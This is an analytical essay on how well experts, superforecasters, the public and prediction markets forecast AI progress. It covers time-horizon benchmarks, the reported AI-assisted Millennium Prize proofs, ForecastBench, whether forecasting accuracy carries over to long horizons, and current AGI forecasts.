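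When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, which the institute gave panelists as a baseline. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That result was already close to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts and above the public's, with more than seven months of the year left.

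The forecasts look like an extension of the old trend from the old baseline. According to Planned Obsolescence, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or roughly every seven months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in late April becomes

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

by the end of December, which is the experts' median. The same calculation from 3.1 hours in early May gives about 6.7 hours. Panelists may have reached their answers some other way, but if this is roughly what they did, their mistake was to trust a baseline that was about to go out of date. The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast had the same problem.

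METR measures some models late and skips others, so panelists also had to guess which models it would measure. In August its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured, and the latest record was still the 3 hours 6 minutes from May. METR had already tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June (METR, 2026), and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. The tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities, though METR thought the results were consistent with roughly the usual rate of progress. In the title of METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

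A record can't fall, so the year's result will be at least 3.1 hours. A newer model on the usual trend would raise it above all three medians.

The gap between 3.4 and 3.5 hours is far too small to separate experts from superforecasters. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), which examined uncertainty in how long people take, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's measure is therefore much better for judging whether panelists predicted the right growth rate than whether they predicted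 the right number of hours.

Doublings may not all mean the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The panel was forecasting progress in the harder range, which gave its members some reason for caution.

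Together, the experts' two horizon forecasts are very cautious. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. If that took until 2030, each doubling would take more than two years instead of seven months. The medians come from separate questions, though, so the same experts may not have held both views. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the old trend would reach 8 hours in early 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is closer to that than the experts' 2030, and the public's forecast of 2037 would require progress almost to stop.

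### A Millennium Prize problem

The panel's largest miss so far was on mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public from August 18 to September 15, 2025. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the problems.

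The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers, as did each type of expert. Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or 18 months. They also pointed to the Olympiad gold medals. Doubters replied that school contests use known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Some doubters thought AI would need an entirely new design, and others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years.

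On September 8, 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal AI system and includes a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 copies of the system worked on it together. The optimists had predicted that AI would solve this problem, but they expected a different company to do it.

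OpenAI's own staff were surprised. They had set the system to work on all six open problems only a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. Even Noam Brown, who had offered to bet on an Olympiad gold two months before that contest, told reporters, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

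Then, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checking programs by the next day. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The panel's question covers both solving and assisting, so either proof would count.

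A forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, spread evenly over the period, puts the chance of a solution in the first twelve months at

1 − 0.9^(12/27.5) ≈ 4.5%.

The median expert would therefore have given this outcome a one-in-22 chance. If the proofs count, the Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. One event settles all three forecasts, so these aren't three separate mistakes.

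The rules could still change the score for 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many forecasters who gave low probabilities cited this as a reason why 2027 was nearly impossible and 2030 unlikely. If the question did require an award, the September proof couldn't qualify before September 2028, and 10% for 2027 would be a good forecast. The wording refers to solving a problem, not winning a prize, so "Yes" is the natural answer. But someone who gave 2% because of the waiting period was wrong about the rules, and their score would be weak evidence of how well they understood AI.

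The result is more useful for comparing individuals than groups. An expert who gave 50% by 2030 considered a solution five times as likely as one who gave 10%, and the outcome favours the first expert by that factor. It favours neither experts nor superforecasters as a group, because their answers were so similar. It also doesn't help to judge markets, because no published comparison seems to include prices from Metaculus, Manifold or Polymarket on this question from the same two months.

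### AI against the superforecasters

The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, and the institute called them "the most bullish group" in its blog post.

Good Judgment objected to that summary. The full report also said that forecasters disagreed about what beating the score would mean, which the blog post mentioned only briefly. Many who gave early dates thought the test made an AI win easier. They said that the superforecasters' forecasts were old, dating from 2024, and that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the score by chance. Others thought that questions about weather, sports and financial data rewarded access to data more than judgment.

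The superforecasters expected AI to reach this measurable milestone sooner than the other groups did. Good Judgment is right that their early date doesn't show they expected AI to become better than them at forecasting in general. Good Judgment also wrote at the time that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on ForecastBench's market questions, but Cassi's system overtook them on those questions within months.

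In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found parity between AI systems and superforecasters, whereas the panel had forecast that AI would win. The institute could not distinguish the superforecasters' overall score from those of Cassi's system and systems from xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). A p-value of 0.14 is compatible with equal skill, but also with an AI system that is somewhat worse. AI systems did better against superforecasters on the questions that software generates from data. They had matched superforecasters on these in May, and 17 entries were ahead in preliminary results by July.

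So the question may not have resolved in July, but AI needed very little further improvement. The experts' forecast of 2030 and the public's forecast of 2033 now look much too late, and even 2028 may be. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots on Metaculus' own ranking, so AI had not caught up with the best humans on every test by mid-2026.

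### Why the first results make forecasters look too cautious

The panel seems to have expected too little progress on all three questions, and on two others. In its first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. In June 2026, Manifold's traders were almost certain that AI would pass that level within the year. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the Forecasting Research Institute published its report on that survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

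The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the report noted. A score of 14% meant solving about two problems, and 33% meant solving five. The best models had each solved one, and four earlier models had solved three different problems between them. The standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points. Yet the result can't go down, because a lower score on a later set of problems won't replace it.

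A bigger problem, which also affected Metaculus' date questions, is that early events resolve first. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives 20% to each of 50 independent AI milestones by the end of 2030, about ten will happen. If they are equally likely at any time, about two will happen in the first year, and those will be the only questions with answers. The panel's Brier score at that point will be 0.64, but its score for all 50 questions at the end of 2030 will be about 0.16.

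The Millennium question is of this kind, as are the questions about when AI will complete 8-hour tasks and when it will beat superforecasters. The time horizon question has a fixed date, the end of 2026, but the forecast is for the longest time horizon reached by then. A result in May could therefore show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can know it was too high until the end of December.

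Selection can't explain why the record time horizon doubled during a three-week survey, or why the experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for the end of 2030 was out of date within months. These early results are good evidence against the most cautious panelists' forecasts on those questions, but poor evidence of how often the panel is too cautious, because nobody can yet count the forecasts that will prove too high.

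The institute doesn't seem to have published any accuracy scores for the panel. A fair score would cover every question due by a given date, including those on which AI might fall short of expectations. The median expert expects about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2026 to have a year's experience or less. For 2027, the median expert expects AI to use 4% of US electricity and AI-discovered drugs to account for 1.6% of the sales of recently approved drugs. Murphy and colleagues plan to use the results of such forecasts to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about the longer run.

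## Whether accuracy over one year carries over to longer AI timelines

Using the panel's most accurate members as guides to the longer run assumes that people who forecast well this year will tend to forecast well next year, and that being able to predict next year's benchmark scores gives some advantage in predicting the 2030s and 2040s. Many contests have tested whether good forecasters stay accurate, but hardly anyone has tested whether their accuracy carries over to distant dates, because it takes so long to find out whether those forecasts were right.

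### How often success repeats

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots forecast about fifty news events. Two humans and two bots from the spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot from the startup Preseen had fallen to 40th.

The Cup's four repeats out of ten are modest evidence of lasting skill. The number expected from luck alone depends on the size of the field. The spring Cup had 1,130 entrants, and if results were pure luck, 0.1 of the ten would repeat on average. But most entrants skip many questions, and *AI forecasting in 2026* counts only 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them. If only those 54 had a real chance and all of them came back for the summer, about two of the ten would repeat by luck on average, and four or more would repeat about 7% of the time.

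One of Metaculus' own bots shows how much participation affects rankings. The bot, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn, in the top 7% both times. Among people who answered most of the questions, it placed 37th of 51 and 23rd of 42, in the lower half both times.

FutureEval, the current name of Metaculus' tournament for bots, has more questions and so gives a better test. In spring 2026 the bots answered 198 scored questions on their own and another 99 that ten Pro Forecasters also answered. Metaculus picked the ten bots with the highest totals on the first set, and six of them were also among the ten best on the second, where about 0.6 would be expected by chance. Both sets came from the same few months, though, and even 297 questions were too few to tell the leaders apart. The top ten bots' average scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9,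 with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

The Pros led the bot team by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points in the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, then by 1.25 points in spring 2026. A 20-point lead means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1% more. Luck could explain the leads of 9 and 1.25 points. Metaculus had chosen the Pros for their earlier results, so their lead in all five comparisons is good evidence that success repeats at the same horizon.

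A forecaster's rank can also fall while its skill stays the same. A Metaculus bot running on OpenAI's o3 finished 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. A year later, with almost the same instructions, it was outside the top 20 because its rivals had improved.

Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* gives one person's results in nine contests between 2023 and 2025. The best was 2nd of 838, in the last quarter of 2023. In the next quarter, the same person came 552nd of 709. The other seven results were all in the top 7%, so judging this forecaster on the bad quarter alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

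Three of the nine contests had questions covering a whole year. The forecaster placed in the top 7%, 2% and 5% in those, about as well as in most of the quarterly contests. This is slight evidence that skill at forecasting three months ahead carries over to twelve, but it comes from one person, and people with poor records seldom publish them. Even this forecaster did worse than the crowd in the 2025 contest, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.17 for the aggregate forecast.

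### What accurate people believe about the long run

The 2022 persuasion tournament collected near-term forecasts and estimates of risks by 2100 from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the long-run risks. More accurate forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as less accurate ones, and the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

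The tournament could have missed a moderate link. With 169 participants, luck alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If skill accounts for 30% of the variation in these scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as only

0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16,

which is barely distinguishable from zero.

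The AI Digest survey for 2025 gave a similar result for AI timelines. Respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. Epoch AI reports that the first group's average forecasting score on these benchmark questions was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, a small lead that could easily be luck (p = 0.39).

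Both studies are about which beliefs accurate people hold, and even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that those beliefs are true. Suppose the most accurate quarter of the tournament had put the risk from AI at a tenth of everyone else's figure. A habit of expecting little change could explain this, because it earns good scores over two quiet years and leads to a low estimate for 2100, whether or not the rest of the century is quiet. Researchers can't find out whether near-term skill carries over until the same people's longer forecasts resolve. The tournament's next batch comes due in 2030, eight years after participants made them.

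### Accuracy at longer horizons

An early breakdown of Metaculus' record gives the community prediction's Brier score at different times before questions resolved.

| Time before resolution | All subjects (questions) | AI category (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
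| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | – |

The table can't show how fast accuracy on AI questions fades, even though forecasts in the AI column seem to become no better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, about six months ahead. The one-year figure comes from only 13 questions and the three-year figure from one. The questions also change from row to row, because only those open for three years can have a three-year score. On the same pool of AI questions, the weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.128 at resolution and 0.107 a year before, and lower scores are better. Forecasters know at least as much at resolution as they did a year before, so the better score must come from an easier set of questions.

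Older forecasts don't help much either. Luke Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that most of them were too vague to score, gave no probabilities or had no simple rule to compare with. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", with no explanation of what would count as one. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts were precise, but most of them reached only one to six months ahead.

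The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some better data by then, but most of the forecasts hadn't reached their deadlines. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last outcomes were known in 2022. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of a rule that always predicts no change.

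| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Others | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Errors grew with time, but the forecasts were still informative after 25 years. Specialists on nuclear weapons were more accurate than non-specialists at every horizon, while specialists on borders had no advantage at any horizon. In both subjects, the five-year comparison was a fair guide to the 25-year comparison.

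Part of that agreement comes from how the questions were set up. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 counted as a "Yes" for the 1997 group at 5, 10 and 25 years, so anyone who predicted them scored well at all three. The specialists' lead also depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI benchmarks can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a few years, so forecasts about AI may lose their value much sooner.

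The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. On average, the specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25 years, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. But for 50 and 100 years ahead, the two groups gave almost the same averages (29% against 30%, and 40% against 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate over the shorter periods didn't help anyone choose between long-run estimates.

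### Why skill might or might not carry over

Many good forecasting habits help whether the outcome is a month or a decade away. Forecasters avoid some mistakes by knowing how often the claims they are 90% sure of turn out wrong, checking how often similar things have happened, and changing their minds at a sensible speed. Tetlock and colleagues cite studies in which the better short-range forecasters updated more rationally and made finer distinctions between probabilities.

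In their own data, specialists on nuclear weapons were also the most consistent at turning short-term risks into long-term ones. If an event has the same chance f of happening in every period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 10% chance each year adds up to about 65% over ten years. Most people in the study who began with a risk of at least 10% raised it too little as the period grew longer. Someone who makes this mistake about AI could have a sensible forecast for 2027 but one that is far too low for 2037. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving top forecasters no extra weight would require certainty that a sudden break has made their past skill worthless.

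Other habits may help over a few months and hurt over decades. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That was good advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No". Over 20 years, small changes add up and unlikely events have many more chances to happen. Superforecasters' caution hurt their accuracy on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that the people who forecast best in normal times are the most exposed when something extreme happens.

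A larger obstacle for AI timelines is that people who expect the same results next year can disagree about what those results mean for later years. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project expected AGI around 2031 when he compared his views with those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI cites the two as an example of disagreement about what benchmarks mean. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A forecaster could therefore predict next year's RE-Bench score exactly and still be wrong about whether AI can take over that research.

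Questions about AI's use in the economy would separate those two views better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but that their usefulness is growing only at the pace expected by people with long timelines. AI companies' revenue in 2025 is a counterexample, since it grew far faster than even the optimistic respondents to the AI Digest survey expected. But revenue is only a rough guide to how much work AI can do without people.

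Skilled forecasters can agree on a long-range question and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. They may all be right or all be making the same mistake, and nobody will know for 14 years. The systems also put the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. The author, who supports such a treaty, didn't accept those answers, arguing that forecasters have little tested record on such unusual events. That doubt is reasonable, but people can also use it to dismiss forecasts they dislike.

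### How far one result moves the odds

Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 and Ben gives 20%. Someone who trusts them equally would estimate 45%. Ana and Ben also forecast whether a benchmark record will pass a certain score by next December. Ana gives this a 60% chance and Ben gives 50%.

If the record passes that score, the odds in favour of Ana's view rise by a factor of 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2. The onlooker should now give her view a weight of 55% instead of 50%, so the chance of AGI by 2035 becomes

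0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 20% ≈ 47%.

If the record falls short, the factor is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 and the chance of AGI drops to 42%. After a year, the forecast has moved by only two or three percentage points.

More questions help, but slowly. If Ana's 60% is exactly right, each independent question of this kind adds an average of

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

to the logarithm of the odds in her favour. To reach 95% confidence in her view, the onlooker needs the odds to reach 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94. That takes about 146 questions on average, and more if one strong model can settle several of them at once. If Ana and Ben give the same probability, as Lifland and Erdil might on some benchmarks, the factor is 1 and no number of questions will help.

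People with rival views can save a lot of time by looking for questions on which they strongly disagree. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad could shift the odds between their views by a factor of two. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a study of whether expertise gives a clear advantage on forecasts more than 25 years ahead. Sceptics think the study has a 10% chance of finding an advantage, and optimists think it has a 50% chance. If it found one, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the optimists' view a probability of 83%. If it didn't, they should give the sceptics' view 64%.

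The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "Yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a "No" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91 ≈ 1.09. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, an undecided reader's trust in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 52%, because the result would be almost no evidence of which group understood AI better.

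### Prices on events ten years away

Market prices have an additional problem at long horizons because the cost of tying up money grows with every year until the payout. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. The exchange pays no interest on stakes, while safe investments elsewhere pay 5% a year. The contract's average payout is 50 cents, but the trader could have the same amount in ten years by safely investing about 31 cents today (50 / 1.05¹⁰). Buying "Yes" is therefore worthwhile only below 31 cents. "No" is likewise worth buying only below 31 cents, when "Yes" costs more than 69 cents, so the trader has no reason to correct a "Yes" price between 31 and 69 cents.

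At any price between 31 and 69 cents, a trader who cares only about the average return and plans to wait for the result does better by staying out. In general, for a probability p, an interest rate r and a wait of T years, "Yes" is worth buying only below

p / (1 + r)ᵀ,

and "No" is worth buying only when the price of "Yes" is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

| Years until payout | No trade if the chance is 50% | No trade if the chance is 10% |
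|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–52 cents | 10–14 cents |
| 5 | 39–61 cents | 8–29 cents |
| 10 | 31–69 cents | 6–45 cents |

The last column matters most when reading a market's price for an unlikely event. If a few enthusiasts have pushed a ten-year contract to 40 cents, traders who are sure the true chance is 10% still have no reason to correct the price. For contracts that end within a year, this effect distorts the price by only a few cents.

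Traders don't always hold a contract until the question resolves. Someone who expects good news about AI next month can buy now and sell after the price rises, even if only to 50 cents. But this trade is a bet on other traders' opinions, and it keeps the price accurate only if someone eventually has a reason to care about the outcome.

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions, and some do. If traders earn only about 1% a year less than they would by investing elsewhere, the price range for a ten-year question with a 50% chance narrows from 31–69 cents to about 45–55 cents.

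Paying interest to traders doesn't help if nobody will be able to collect on the contract. AI Impacts, a research project on AI's future, points out that markets can't reward people for correctly predicting an outcome that prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI might cause human extinction. Suppose a trader sees an even chance of AGI within ten years and a one-in-five chance that, if it arrives, nobody will be left to collect. A "Yes" contract that pays $1 is then worth 40 cents to that trader, or about 25 cents after subtracting lost interest. Traders who think AGI is more dangerous will therefore pay less for the contract, even if they think it equally likely.

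### Current forecasts of AGI

Published dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
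| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and several other tests | Median April 2030 |
| Manifold, April 2026 | The same as on Metaculus | Average 2036 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition for the panel is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system has to beat 90% of human professionals, at their 2025 level of performance, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks.

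The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Combining that 80% with their dates gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The panel answered in the spring, before the AI-assisted proofs of two Millennium Prize problems that autumn, so its next forecasts may be earlier.

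About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. The question requires a single system that can hold a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with human judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also pass other tests, including assembling a complicated model car. Neither this definition nor the panel's is harder in every respect, because AI could pass these tests without being able to replace most professionals, or replace most professionals without being able to build the car.

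Barnett (2020) wrote the Metaculus question on general AI, for which the site's estimate in October 2025 was October 2033. By late 2026 the estimate had moved three and a half years earlier. The choice of tests can change the estimate even more than a year of news. In October 2025 the site's estimate for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, was August 2027, six years before the estimate for the full version. Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, but they also have little at stake, since the question can stay open until December 2199.

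Manifold's copy of this question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, had only 23 traders. Its date of 2036 is an average over a range that extends to 2100, and a small chance of a very late date raises an average much more than a median. For example, if a crowd gives an 80% chance to dates around 2030 and a 20% chance to dates around 2060, its median is about 2030 but its average is about 2036. The two sites' forecasts are also from different months, so the six-year gap isn't evidence that Manifold's traders expect AGI later than Metaculus' forecasters do.
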